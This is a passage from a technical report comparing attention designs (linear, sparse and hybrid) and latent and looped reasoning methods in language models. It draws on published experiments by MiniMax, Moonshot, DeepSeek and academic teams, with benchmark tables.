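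The third task combined these skills: the shuffled variables held positions in the list, and the model had to give the entry at one of them. An agent does something similar when it follows a long series of file renames and then quotes a line from the right file. Only the hybrid remained accurate, and without the wider range for β, its accuracy dropped to 57% on the longest programs. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this problem at any length and that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, neither kind of layer can do so alone.

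These layers still eventually stop tracking the state correctly. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that linear updates can't correct small errors in a tracked state. Suppose rounding has turned (7, 3) into (7.1, 3). Two swaps should leave the cups unchanged, so they also leave the error unchanged, and new errors add to it.

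Chung and colleagues trained models to track the order of three objects for up to 60 steps and tested them on longer sequences. Two-layer versions of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention remained at least 90% accurate up to 200 steps. Older recurrent networks with non-linear updates, which can correct small errors in their state, were that accurate up to 1,000 steps, the longest length tested. One linear design was too, so errors don't always build up quickly in linear models. Non-linear updates are hard to compute in parallel, which is one reason developers moved away from them.

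An agent can avoid the drift by writing down the current state, because tokens are exact. A transformer can do this too, so the recurrent layer's main advantage is that it needs fewer written steps.

### Sparse attention keeps the cache

Sparse attention also reduces the computation needed for long texts, but it keeps every earlier token and uses only a few of them for each query. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version in which a small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a rough score for the current query. The main attention then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. DeepSeek first trained the indexer to imitate the scores of full attention.

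For a text of L tokens, the main attention's work falls from order L² to order L × 2,048. At one million tokens, each new token draws on about one in 490 earlier tokens. The indexer still scores every earlier token, so its work grows with L². It takes much less computation than full attention, but *IndexCache* (2026) notes that it becomes a significant part of attention's computation in long contexts.

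| At one million tokens | Full attention | Sparse attention | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stored, one head of width 128 | 256 million | 256 million, plus the index | 16,384 |
| Work for a new token | Compare with every key | Score every token roughly, then read 2,048 | Update and read one matrix |
| Can the model retrieve an early detail exactly? | Yes, if attention finds it | Yes, if the indexer selects it | Only if the state has preserved it |

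Sparse attention therefore doesn't solve the memory problem. *Twindex* (2026) points out that at a million tokens, memory still limits how many requests one processor can serve. But the indexer's mistakes are temporary. If it misses the user's remark about exported files at call forty, the remark is still in the cache at call forty-five, and a different query may find it. Once a linear layer has overwritten the remark, the agent can recover it only from another layer or by reading the text again.

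## Have hybrid models held up on long agent tasks?

Hybrid models have held up well enough that several companies now offer them for long agent jobs. A hybrid uses linear attention in most of its layers and a more exact kind, usually full attention, in the rest, so it can still look up an earlier token precisely. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters, came second on an outside test of long office work. But there is no clean comparison of hybrid and full-attention models on agent tasks. The experiments that trained both kinds the same way didn't test them as agents, and the agent scores come from models that differ in much more than their attention.

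### MiniMax's first hybrid

MiniMax adopted linear attention early, dropped it for full attention, and later replaced that with another method. *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (李, 2026) describes how this began. Zhong Yiran, who later led the design of the MiniMax-01 network, had worked on linear attention since 2021 but had never trained a model above 15 billion parameters. In late 2023 he was almost 99% sure that the method would work at hundreds of billions. He guessed that MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, put the odds at about even. Yan still agreed to the project, which would take up over 80% of the company's research and development resources.

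A purely linear model with 15 billion parameters performed nearly as well as a transformer. Larger ones had trouble finding exact details in long texts, the usual weakness of a fixed-size state. MiniMax therefore put full attention back into one of every eight layers and used Lightning Attention, a form of linear attention, in the other seven. After about 3,700 pretraining experiments, it began training a model with 456 billion parameters in mid-2024. MiniMax-01 came out in January 2025 with a context window of up to 4 million tokens. The reasoning model M1, released later that year, kept the same design.

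### Why M2 went back to full attention

In October 2025 MiniMax released M2, which uses full attention in every layer. The company's reasons come from its pretraining lead, Haohai Sun, in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*

MiniMax's first hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks of the time, such as MMLU for general knowledge and MATH for competition mathematics. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to find one fact to know what to look for next. The booking agent does this when it goes from a failing test to the function the test calls, and then to the file that sets the time zone.

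Sun doesn't say what caused the weakness. Each exact lookup may need its own full-attention layer. A 48-layer transformer has 48 such layers, but a hybrid with one in eight has only six, so it has fewer chances to use the result of one lookup in the next before it writes a token.

MiniMax designed tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. Sun still worried that the new tests might stop predicting real performance in a bigger model, and that the hybrid might have other weaknesses nobody had thought to test. "We haven't run those experiments yet," Sun writes. Harder tasks also take far more computation before a difference between two models becomes statistically clear. MiniMax chose full attention for M2 because it could predict how that design would behave, so the choice doesn't show that hybrids reason badly.

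Sun's other reasons concern the practical work of running a model:

- **Low precision.** Linear attention is much more sensitive to rounding. Each update to a linear layer's state builds on the last one, so errors can accumulate, whereas an entry in a KV cache stays as the model wrote it. MiniMax had run into serious precision problems when it trained M1 with reinforcement learning.
- **Prefix caching.** Suppose the booking agent has read 40,000 tokens and the harness wants to return to token 20,000 and try another repair. With a KV cache, it can throw away the later entries and keep the rest. A linear layer has blended all 40,000 tokens into one matrix, so the system needs a copy of the state from exactly that point, or it must read the first 20,000 tokens again.
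- **Speculative decoding.** To write faster, a system can let a small model guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them all in one pass. If the third guess is wrong, a transformer deletes the cache entries from there on. A linear layer has to go back to its state before the mistake.

Sun thought all three problems were solvable. In theory, linear attention takes less computation than full attention after a few thousand tokens, but the existing software spent so much time moving data in and out of memory that it wasted much of the chips' computing power.

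MiniMax had also tried sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to recent tokens. It converted a model already trained with full attention, and performance dropped noticeably as the context grew. Sun's explanation is that the attention heads that retrieve earlier text form early in pretraining, and later training can hardly change them. This is a good reason to be wary of converting a finished model, but it is weaker evidence against a hybrid trained with mixed layers from the start.

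### Kimi Linear's matched comparison

In the same month, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, published a result that seems to contradict MiniMax's. In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a hybrid and a full-attention model with an identical recipe. Both had 48 billion parameters, used 3 billion of them per token and were trained on the same 1.4 trillion tokens. The hybrid repeats a pattern of three Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) layers and one full-attention layer. KDA is a refinement of Gated DeltaNet, and the researchers also trained a hybrid with ordinary Gated DeltaNet layers.

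| Test (scores out of 100) | Full attention | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, hard general knowledge | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| EvalPlus, programming | 59.5 | 63.1 | 60.2 |
| RULER, retrieval from long texts | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| RepoQA, finding code in a repository | 63.0 | 63.0 | 68.5 |
| LongBench v2, questions about long texts | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
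| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

The overall results favour the hybrid, Kimi Linear, over full attention, but the paper's abstract overstates them by saying that it won by a sizeable margin on every task. Full attention scored higher on three of the eight long-context measures and, after fine-tuning, on EvalPlus.

Kimi Linear's advantage on long texts also depended on leaving position encodings out of its full-attention layers, so that only the linear (KDA) layers track the order of the tokens. When the researchers added rotary position encodings, the usual method, to the full-attention layers, the long-context average fell to 51.8, slightly below the full-attention model's score.

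They then trained both models with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, using the same algorithm and settings. Kimi Linear's accuracy rose faster and further on the training problems and on two separate tests, MATH500 and AIME 2025. This matters because M1's precision problems had appeared during reinforcement learning. But the training covered only mathematics problems, which don't require an agent to keep track of fifty tool results.

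The savings are easier to establish. Only one layer in four needs a growing cache, so the hybrid's cache uses up to 75% less memory. At one million tokens, the hybrid wrote up to six times as many tokens per second, partly because the smaller cache lets one machine serve more conversations at once. It read prompts faster only when they were very long. *Kimi Linear* reports that the two designs took about the same time at 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, while the hybrid was 2.3 times as fast at 512,000 and 2.9 times as fast at a million. A user would therefore notice the difference only at lengths well beyond Sun's theoretical crossover of a few thousand tokens.

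### How both findings can be true

MiniMax found the problem with its hybrid after scaling it up to hundreds of billions of parameters, about ten times the size of Kimi Linear. A weakness that appears only at that size wouldn't show up in Moonshot's experiment, as it didn't in MiniMax's small ones.

The linear layers also differed. Lightning Attention doesn't use the delta rule, so it can't replace an outdated value as precisely as KDA can. In small tests by Zhang and colleagues, Mamba-2, which also lacks the delta rule, failed at reversing a string, recalling pairs and keeping track of stacks, while KDA did best on all three. Even the Gated DeltaNet hybrid fell behind full attention on long texts. Whether linear attention beats full attention therefore depends on the design.

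MiniMax used full attention in one layer of eight and Moonshot in one of four. Zhang and colleagues tried several ratios in a model with 653 million active parameters and measured perplexity, a score for predicting text in which lower is better. On text unlike the training data, the results were:

| Linear layers per full-attention layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None (full attention only) | 5.77 |
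| 1 | 5.66 |
| 3 | 5.65 |
| 7 | 5.70 |
| 15 | 5.82 |

On this test of text prediction, MiniMax's ratio did worse than Moonshot's but still beat full attention. So if the ratio caused the weak multi-hop reasoning, this kind of test would not have shown it. Sun makes the same complaint about standard benchmarks, and it also applies to much of Moonshot's evidence, a large part of which comes from MMLU, MATH and similar tests. The two companies' results don't contradict each other, because Moonshot showed that a good hybrid can match or beat full attention at a moderate size, while MiniMax had reason to doubt that its own older design would do so at a larger one.

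### The rival answer keeps the cache

Alibaba's Qwen team sided with Moonshot. Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen3.5 (2026) both use three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer. DeepSeek V3.2 instead uses sparse attention, which keeps the whole cache but reads only a small part of it for each token.

MiniMax followed DeepSeek when it gave up full attention again. Its M3 model, released in June 2026, uses MiniMax Sparse Attention, which the company says it adopted for long agent jobs. According to 李, the tradeoff had changed since MiniMax-01, when a long context meant a book or report that the model read once. An agent's context is a history of searches, code and error messages that grows with every call, so full attention takes more and more compute as the job goes on.

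*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which divides the earlier text into blocks of 128 tokens, scores every block and reads the best 16, always including the most recent one. DeepSeek's method also reads 2,048 tokens, but a chip can read whole blocks faster than tokens scattered through memory. At one million tokens, the MiniMax method cuts attention's computation per token 28.4-fold. The measured speedups were smaller, 14.2 times for reading a prompt and 7.6 times for writing, because choosing and fetching the blocks takes time.

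Sun co-wrote the paper, and this time MiniMax published a matched test. The researchers trained a full-attention model and a sparse one from scratch, each with 109 billion parameters (6 billion active), on 3 trillion tokens. The sparse model scored 67.2 on MMLU, against 67.0 for full attention, and 77.5 against 75.0 on RULER at 32,000 tokens, but it was a point behind on a set of reasoning tasks. The researchers also converted a trained full-attention model to sparse attention, which worked much better than the earlier attempt with sliding windows. One likely reason is that a sliding window drops all distant text, while an indexer can still select it. The converted model nearly matched full attention at 128,000 tokens but was about two points worse at ranking and using retrieved documents. Lai and colleagues list the remaining gap in long-context retrieval as a problem to solve.

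For agent tasks, they reported only perplexity. On SWE-bench, the set of real software bugs, it was 1.216 for full attention and 1.218 for the sparse model trained from scratch, so both typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 82%. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the text of a task, not whether it can fix the bug. Because it is an average, it can also hide bad recall, as it did with linear models. In a repair, one badly predicted token could be the name of the function that has to change.

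### What the companies shipped in late 2026

Moonshot put its hybrid to the test that MiniMax had worried about. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) describes Kimi K3, released in July 2026, as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many as the model in the matched comparison, and a context window of a million tokens. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* confirms that it kept the ratio of three KDA layers to one full-attention layer.

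The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third on its overall index at launch. *最像DeepSeek的Kimi K3，没有复制关键一击* (许, 2026) reports that only Claude Fable 5 did better than K3 on a test of long knowledge-work tasks. In its own test, Moonshot gave several models up to 24 hours to speed up programs for graphics chips. K3 was competitive with Fable 5 and well ahead of GPT 5.6 Sol, but some of the programs implemented Moonshot's own attention layers, which may have given K3 an advantage.

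These results make it hard to argue that a hybrid must break down at scale or on long tasks. They don't show that K3 is better than it would have been with full attention. Moonshot says K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor, K2, but the company changed the attention, the connections between layers, the experts, the training methods and the data at the same time, so the gain can't be attributed to the attention alone.

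MiniMax stayed with sparse attention. TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026) reports that the company launched its next flagship in early December. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters, and all 68 of its attention layers are sparse. MiniMax says that the cache takes a quarter as much memory per token as the previous version's. The system also moves most of the cache to ordinary solid-state drives while the model generates text. This works because each token needs only a few blocks of the cache, and the indexer selects them early enough to load them while the chip is still computing the previous layer. Sparse attention still requires storing the whole past, but most of it no longer has to be kept in the most expensive memory.

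MiniMax reports that M4 on a Huawei chip handles three times as many tokens as Kimi K3.1, K3's successor, does on Nvidia's GB300 when both generate 100 tokens per second. Both the models and the chips differ, so the comparison is better evidence about MiniMax's whole system than about sparse attention versus hybrids.

Other developers now combine linear and sparse attention. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, from August 2026, keeps Qwen's three Gated DeltaNet layers in each group of four but uses sparse attention in the fourth. In GLM-5.3-Flash, 34 of the 45 layers use Moonshot's KDA and the other 11 use a version of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Neither model has any full-attention layers. If they do well on long tasks, they will weaken the idea that a hybrid needs full attention as a safeguard, but 李 describes their designs without reporting a matched test of them.

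### Which results say something about agents?

| Evidence | Same training for both designs? | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's early hybrids against full attention | Not stated | Benchmarks, then multi-hop reasoning |
| Kimi Linear against full attention | Yes | Knowledge, mathematics, code, long texts |
| MiniMax Sparse Attention against full attention | Yes | The same kinds of task, plus prediction of agent text |
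| Kimi K3 against other companies' models | No | Long office and programming jobs |
| MiniMax M3 and M4 against other companies' models | No | Programming and other agent tasks |

M3 scored 59.0% on SWE-Bench Pro and 66.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Like K3's scores, these show what an agent can do with more efficient attention, but not how much the change in attention helped or hurt performance.

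Experiments described earlier provide a little more evidence from two hybrids. Qwen3-Next was good at keeping a running total, and Qwen3.5-9B did much better as an agent when it could see its past attempts. So a hybrid can make good use of a record of its own work. The experiments weren't meant to compare attention designs, though, and a transformer might have improved just as much.

A fair test would be simple but expensive. A company would train a large hybrid model and a large standard transformer on the same data, give both the same reinforcement learning in the same environments, and then test them on jobs that take hundreds of tool calls. Some of those jobs should depend on something the user mentioned only once, at the start.

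### What an agent gains from a cheaper context

At 1,000 tokens per call, a million-token window holds about a thousand calls, enough for twenty repairs like the one in the booking program. An agent with that much room can put off compaction, which also delays the risk that a summary will leave out the user's remark about exported files.

Cheaper tokens also let developers run more attempts for the same money. Suppose an agent completes a very long job 30% of the time, and a developer can afford six attempts for the previous price of one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. This helps only if tests or a reviewer can tell which attempt worked. The sixfold saving is Kimi Linear's best case, at a million tokens. The gain would be much smaller for the booking agent, whose last prompt was 50,000 tokens long.

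Efficient attention doesn't guarantee a cheap agent either. 许 reports that K3 cost $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost about $0.04. Cost also depends on the model's size, the number of tokens it writes and the company's prices. The agent's tools use resources too. In *一百万Token之外，Kimi K3开始学习“暂停”* (许, 2026), the same journalist reports that Moonshot created over 51 million sandboxes, or temporary computers, to train and test K3. Some spent up to 98% of their time waiting for the model, so Moonshot freezes them while they wait and can resume them in as little as 49 milliseconds, with their files and running programs intact.

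Freezing a sandbox lets an agent continue a job after a pause but doesn't make it better at the next job. 许 compares a million-token context window to a bigger desk, though the window is still empty at the start of a new session.

A longer context window also doesn't ensure that an agent learns from what is in it. The agents that Asawa and colleagues tested often repeated early mistakes even when their whole history was in the context, so a longer window would not have helped.

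## Can a model reason better without writing its thoughts down?

Models can sometimes reason better without writing their thoughts down, although most of the evidence comes from small models. Efficient attention reduces the memory needed to keep each token a model writes, while latent reasoning is meant to reduce the number of tokens by carrying out intermediate steps in the model's internal vectors. Above a billion parameters, models that feed a vector back in as if it were the next word have mostly done worse than models that write out their reasoning. Models that run the same layers several times before producing each token have done better, including on a test of software repair. They usually write out their reasoning as well, so the repeated passes add to chain of thought more than they replace it.

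### How much can a token carry?

Choosing one option from N can convey at most log₂N bits, so a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. The model picks that token using a vector of thousands of numbers. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares a token of about 15 bits with a vector of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, which has room for 40,960 bits, about 2,700 times as many.

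This comparison assumes that every bit of the vector is useful. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives more cautious formulas for the capacity of n text tokens and m latent ones:

text capacity = n × log₂V

latent capacity = m × d × log₂B

V is the size of the vocabulary, d is the number of entries in the vector that carry usable information, and B is the number of values the model can distinguish in each entry. With only five usable entries and 16 values each, a latent token could hold 20 bits, more than a text token. But the formula measures how much a vector could store, which may be far more than the model stores there or uses later.

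The bandwidth argument also leaves out attention. The KV cache lets the model reuse much of its earlier computation when it processes later tokens. Information has to pass through a written token only to get from the top layers back to the bottom ones.

Writing the reasoning down has advantages too. If an intermediate result is 12, the model reads back exactly 12, and any small error in the vector behind it disappears. Errors can build up in a vector that the model keeps reusing, as they do in the state of a linear-attention layer. People can also read written reasoning, and it is easier to train because a developer can show the model every step of a solution and process all the steps in parallel.

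### Feeding a thought back in

Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", is the best-known early attempt to make a model reason without writing its thoughts down. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues argued in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning. An ordinary model spends about the same amount of computation on every word.

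An ordinary model turns its last vector into a token before it goes on, while Coconut feeds the vector straight back in as the next input. With three continuous thoughts, the inputs are

question, start marker, h₁, h₂, h₃, end marker

Here h₁ is the vector that the top layer produces at the start marker, h₂ is the one it produces when h₁ is fed back in as input, and so on. After the end marker, the model generates its answer normally. Each thought passes through all the layers and then returns to the bottom one, so three thoughts allow a much longer sequence of operations than one forward pass.

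An ordinary model hasn't been trained on such inputs, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually. They first trained the model on written solutions. Then they replaced the first step of each solution with one or two continuous thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on. They scored the model only on the remaining text, so a thought had to help predict that text but didn't have to encode the sentence it replaced.

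The tests used GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. One test used school mathematics problems, and another, ProsQA, used chains of invented categories. A ProsQA problem might state that all daxes are both wugs and zugs, that all wugs are blickets and that Rex is a dax, and then ask whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. The model has to find the right chain among many dead ends.

| Method | School mathematics | Tokens | ProsQA | Tokens |
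|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Coconut without the gradual training | 14.4% | 8.2 | 76.1% | 14.2 |
| Gradual training without any thoughts | 21.6% | 2.3 | 95.5% | 8.2 |

In mathematics, a model using continuous thoughts scored twice as high as one that answered immediately, but lower than one that wrote out its reasoning. On ProsQA, Coconut easily beat written reasoning. Hao and colleagues argued that one vector can hold several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together, while a written chain has to commit to one. In one example, the most likely branch after the first thought had a probability of 0.33, but after the second thought the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

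The last row of the table casts doubt on this. A model that had the gradual training but no continuous thoughts scored almost as well on ProsQA, so the training seems to account for most of the gain.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested the explanation in *The Illusion of Superposition?*. They trained four pretrained models with Coconut, and when they then removed the thoughts, accuracy on ProsQA fell by at most one percentage point. When the researchers translated the thoughts into words, the final answer was already dominant at the first step. The models had apparently learned to solve the problem in a single pass and copy the answer from one thought to the next.

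They also examined Soft Thinking, a method that needs no training and feeds the model a blend of token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities. Although each blend could represent several ideas at once, QwQ-32B, a much larger model, processed it almost exactly as it would have processed the most likely token alone.

Models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts behaved differently. On a simplified ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its thoughts and 13.8% without them, and its vectors showed signs of encoding several candidate steps at once. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) had reported nearly perfect scores on ProsQA for another two-layer model trained this way, compared with 83% for a 12-layer model that wrote out its steps. So continuous thoughts can support a parallel search. But Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suspect that training a model to predict text teaches it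 to commit to one token in its last layers, and nearly every useful agent starts with this training.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer repeats its layers before it writes anything. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, give the basic formula:

h⁽⁰⁾ = Embed(x)

h⁽ʳ⁾ = f(h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾), for r = 1, 2, …, R

scores for the next token = Head(h⁽ᴿ⁾)

Here f is a block of layers. The first loop processes the embeddings of the text x, and each later loop processes the vectors from the previous loop. A block of 24 layers that runs four times is 96 layers deep but needs the weights of only 24. This relaxes the limit on the depth of a single pass, which Rohan Anil complains about. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) points out that the loops take up no room in the context, unlike written steps or Coconut's thoughts. But in the plain version, R loops take R times as long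 as one and need R times as much KV cache.

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on about 800 billion tokens. A few layers at the start turn the text into vectors, a middle block repeats, and a few layers at the end choose the next token. The middle block receives the original input again at every repeat. The researchers varied the number of repeats at random during training so that the model could later work with more or fewer. With 32 repeats, the model is 132 layers deep.

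The first two training runs failed. In one, the vectors for all the tokens in a text became nearly identical. In the other, the model learned not to rely on the loop and predicted text equally well with one repeat or 32. The third run worked after the researchers changed how the network rescales its vectors and lowered the learning rate.

They also trained a twin that ran the middle block only once. After 180 billion tokens, the looped model solved 9% to 10% of school mathematics problems, depending on how strictly the researchers graded the answers, while the twin solved about 2%. The gap was proportionally much smaller on science questions that mainly required recall. The two models had the same number of weights and trained on the same data, but the looped model used far more computation, about as much in training as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters. The repeats therefore helped,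 but a larger model trained with the same computation might have done better.

At the end of training, the looped model solved between 35% and 42% of the mathematics problems with its full number of repeats and none with only one. It scored 31% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where guessing would get 25%. Extra repeats helped more when the prompt contained more material. On a set of science questions, accuracy stopped improving after 8 to 12 repeats if the prompt contained no worked examples, but kept improving up to 32 repeats if it contained 25 or more examples. This is mildly encouraging for agents, which usually have a lot of material in their context.

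### Using knowledge better without storing more

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained a looped family called Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many. The two models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their layers four times. A small component called the exit gate estimates after each loop whether the model should stop, so easy tokens can take fewer loops. The researchers compared Ouro with ordinary models about three times as large:

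| Test (scores out of 100) | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, general knowledge | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| BBH, varied reasoning | 71.0 | 71.0 | 80.5 | 77.7 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500, competition mathematics | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |
| HumanEval, programming | 74.4 | 77.4 | 78.7 | 84.8 |

Ouro saves memory but not computation. Using 1.4 billion weights four times takes about as much arithmetic as using 5.6 billion once, which is more than Qwen3 4B needs. The models also learned from different data, which may explain part of Ouro's large lead on MATH500. After further training to reason in writing, Ouro 2.6B narrowly beat Qwen3-8B on one set of olympiad problems but scored 50.3% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, where Qwen3-8B scored 66.7%.

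Smaller experiments explain the pattern better. In one, Zhu and colleagues trained models on invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, university and other details, and measured how much each model memorised. Models stored about two bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or repeatedly in a loop. At that rate, a model with 1.4 billion parameters can store about 2.8 billion bits.

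Another experiment tested whether models could combine what they knew. They had to work out nested arithmetic expressions and give the answer at once, without writing any steps. On expressions with 24 operations, the results were:

| Network | Layers applied in total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, run once | 2 | 7.5% |
| 12 separate layers, run once | 12 | 34.8% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 12 | 78.0% |
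| 3 layers, run 4 times | 12 | 92.2% |

The bottom three networks do the same amount of computation, so this is a much fairer comparison than the one between Ouro and Qwen3. Looping probably helps because the same arithmetic rules apply at every level of the expression. Twelve separate layers may have to learn those rules several times, while a loop can learn them once and reuse them.

Looping is thus almost the reverse of mixture-of-experts, because extra loops give a model more computation per token without more room for facts.

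A model can't keep looping until it solves a hard problem, though, because the Ouro models became less accurate when they looped more times than they had in training. The smaller model, trained with four loops, scored 41% on MMLU with one loop, 67% with four and 64% with eight. The larger one, after its training in written reasoning, scored 76% on the olympiad problems with four loops and 39% with eight. Zhu and colleagues had first trained with eight loops, but they cut the number to four because training became unstable.

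### A test on software repair

Geiping's and Zhu's teams tested their models only on questions, but Yang and colleagues tested theirs as agents. They trained four versions of a coding model with 7 billion parameters, which ran their layers one, two, three and four times respectively. All four had the same training mixture of 18 trillion tokens and the same fine-tuning.

To keep the loops fast, they used a shortcut called the parallel loop transformer. In the basic design, a token has to finish its first loop before it can start its second. Here, the second loop starts from the token's own embedding plus the first-loop result of the token before it:

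input to loop r for token i = Embed(xᵢ) + h⁽ʳ⁻¹⁾ᵢ₋₁

The system can therefore run the second loop for one token while it runs the first loop for the next token. Later loops also reuse the first loop's KV cache, so memory use barely grows.

On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, the model with one loop scored 43.0% and the model with two scored 64.4%. On Multi-SWE, a second set of repair tasks, the score rose from 14.0% to 31.0%. These gains are big, but the second loop also roughly doubles the computation per token, and a larger ordinary model might also have scored higher. With only one model for each number of loops, luck in training is also hard to rule out.

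The version with three loops scored 27.6%, far below the version with no repetition. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the shortcut, which gives each token its neighbour's result instead of its own. The resulting mismatch stayed about the same size at every loop, while the benefit of another loop shrank quickly after the second. Ouro doesn't use this shortcut and kept improving up to four loops, so other looped models may not show the same drop at three.

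A SWE-bench repair requires an agent to find its way around a real codebase, but the task is much shorter than the day-long jobs on which Moonshot tested Kimi K3. The published experiments on these research models don't include jobs that long, or a series of tasks in which the agent could learn from earlier ones.

### Why latent chains fall behind

Continuous thoughts have had more trouble than loops as models grow. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, compared written reasoning, a strong latent method similar to Coconut, and their own method, LOTUS, on school mathematics:

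| Base model | Written reasoning | Earlier latent method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 42.7% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 58.4% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 71.5% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

Fan and colleagues see two weaknesses in the earlier methods. The model still produces its thoughts one after another, so it loses much of the possible gain in speed. The thoughts also lack a precise target in training, whereas a written step has a correct next token at every position. Without such a target, the thoughts can drift away from useful calculation.

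LOTUS combines loops with padding, blank positions where the model can do extra computation. It adds 150 of them after the question, in six blocks of 25, and runs the model over all of them at once. It then adds the resulting vectors to the blank inputs and repeats. In training, each position has to predict one token of a written solution, and each block covers one step. In use, the model gives the answer without writing those tokens.

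At 3 billion parameters, this nearly matched written reasoning and cut the average thinking time from 339 to 133 milliseconds. When the written solutions used full sentences, the time fell from 964 to 141 milliseconds with almost the same accuracy. Accuracy fell to 63.3% without the written solutions as targets, and to 14.6% when the model was trained with two loops instead of six.

LOTUS makes reasoning faster but depends on already-written solutions. Six blocks were enough because 99% of the training problems took at most six steps. An agent tracing a bug doesn't know how many steps it will need, and nobody can give it the correct chain of thoughts in advance. *MUX* (2026) also relies on written reasoning, because it trains each latent token to represent a stretch of it.

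Adding more latent tokens may not help much either. *Rethinking LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that doubling them from 256 to 512 raised Qwen3-8B's average score on five tests from 59.6% to 60.0%.

### Rewarding every loop

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in agents, so a design that can't benefit from it would be at a serious disadvantage. One reinforcement learning method, GRPO, raises the probability of the tokens in successful attempts, but a continuous thought has no such probability to raise because it isn't chosen from a list. However, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues cite a newer method that trains continuous thoughts with reinforcement learning and roughly matches written reasoning in mathematics.

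Looped models still choose their tokens normally, so developers can train them with GRPO. But when Zhu and colleagues tried GRPO and a related method on Ouro, neither produced a significant gain. One problem was that fast software for generating attempts requires every token to go through the same number of layers, but Ouro's exit gate varies that number. Fixing the number of loops at four solved this problem but didn't improve the results. The researchers suspected that such small models had little left to gain after extensive fine-tuning.

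Williams and Tureci (2026), in *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome*, offer another explanation. GRPO directly rewards only the prediction that the model makes after its last loop. The earlier loops do receive a training signal, but it has to travel back through all the later ones. Their method, RLTT, uses the fact that the model can make a prediction after every loop. For a token in an attempt with advantage A, the two methods try to increase

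GRPO: A × log P₄

RLTT: A × (w₁ log P₁ + w₂ log P₂ + w₃ log P₃ + w₄ log P₄)

Pᵣ is the probability the model assigns to the token after loop r. The weights w add up to 1 and, in the main experiments, came from the exit gate. If an attempt succeeds, RLTT trains even the first loop to favour that attempt's tokens, so the later loops start from a better guess.

Williams and Tureci trained Ouro on mathematics problems with both methods. For the 2.6B model, the average scores were:

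| Training | Five mathematics tests | Four other tests |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 38.8% | 64.5% |
| GRPO | 42.5% | 65.2% |
| RLTT | 51.2% | 71.8% |

GRPO helped here, so standard reinforcement learning can improve looped models. RLTT helped much more, and the improvement carried over to science and programming questions.

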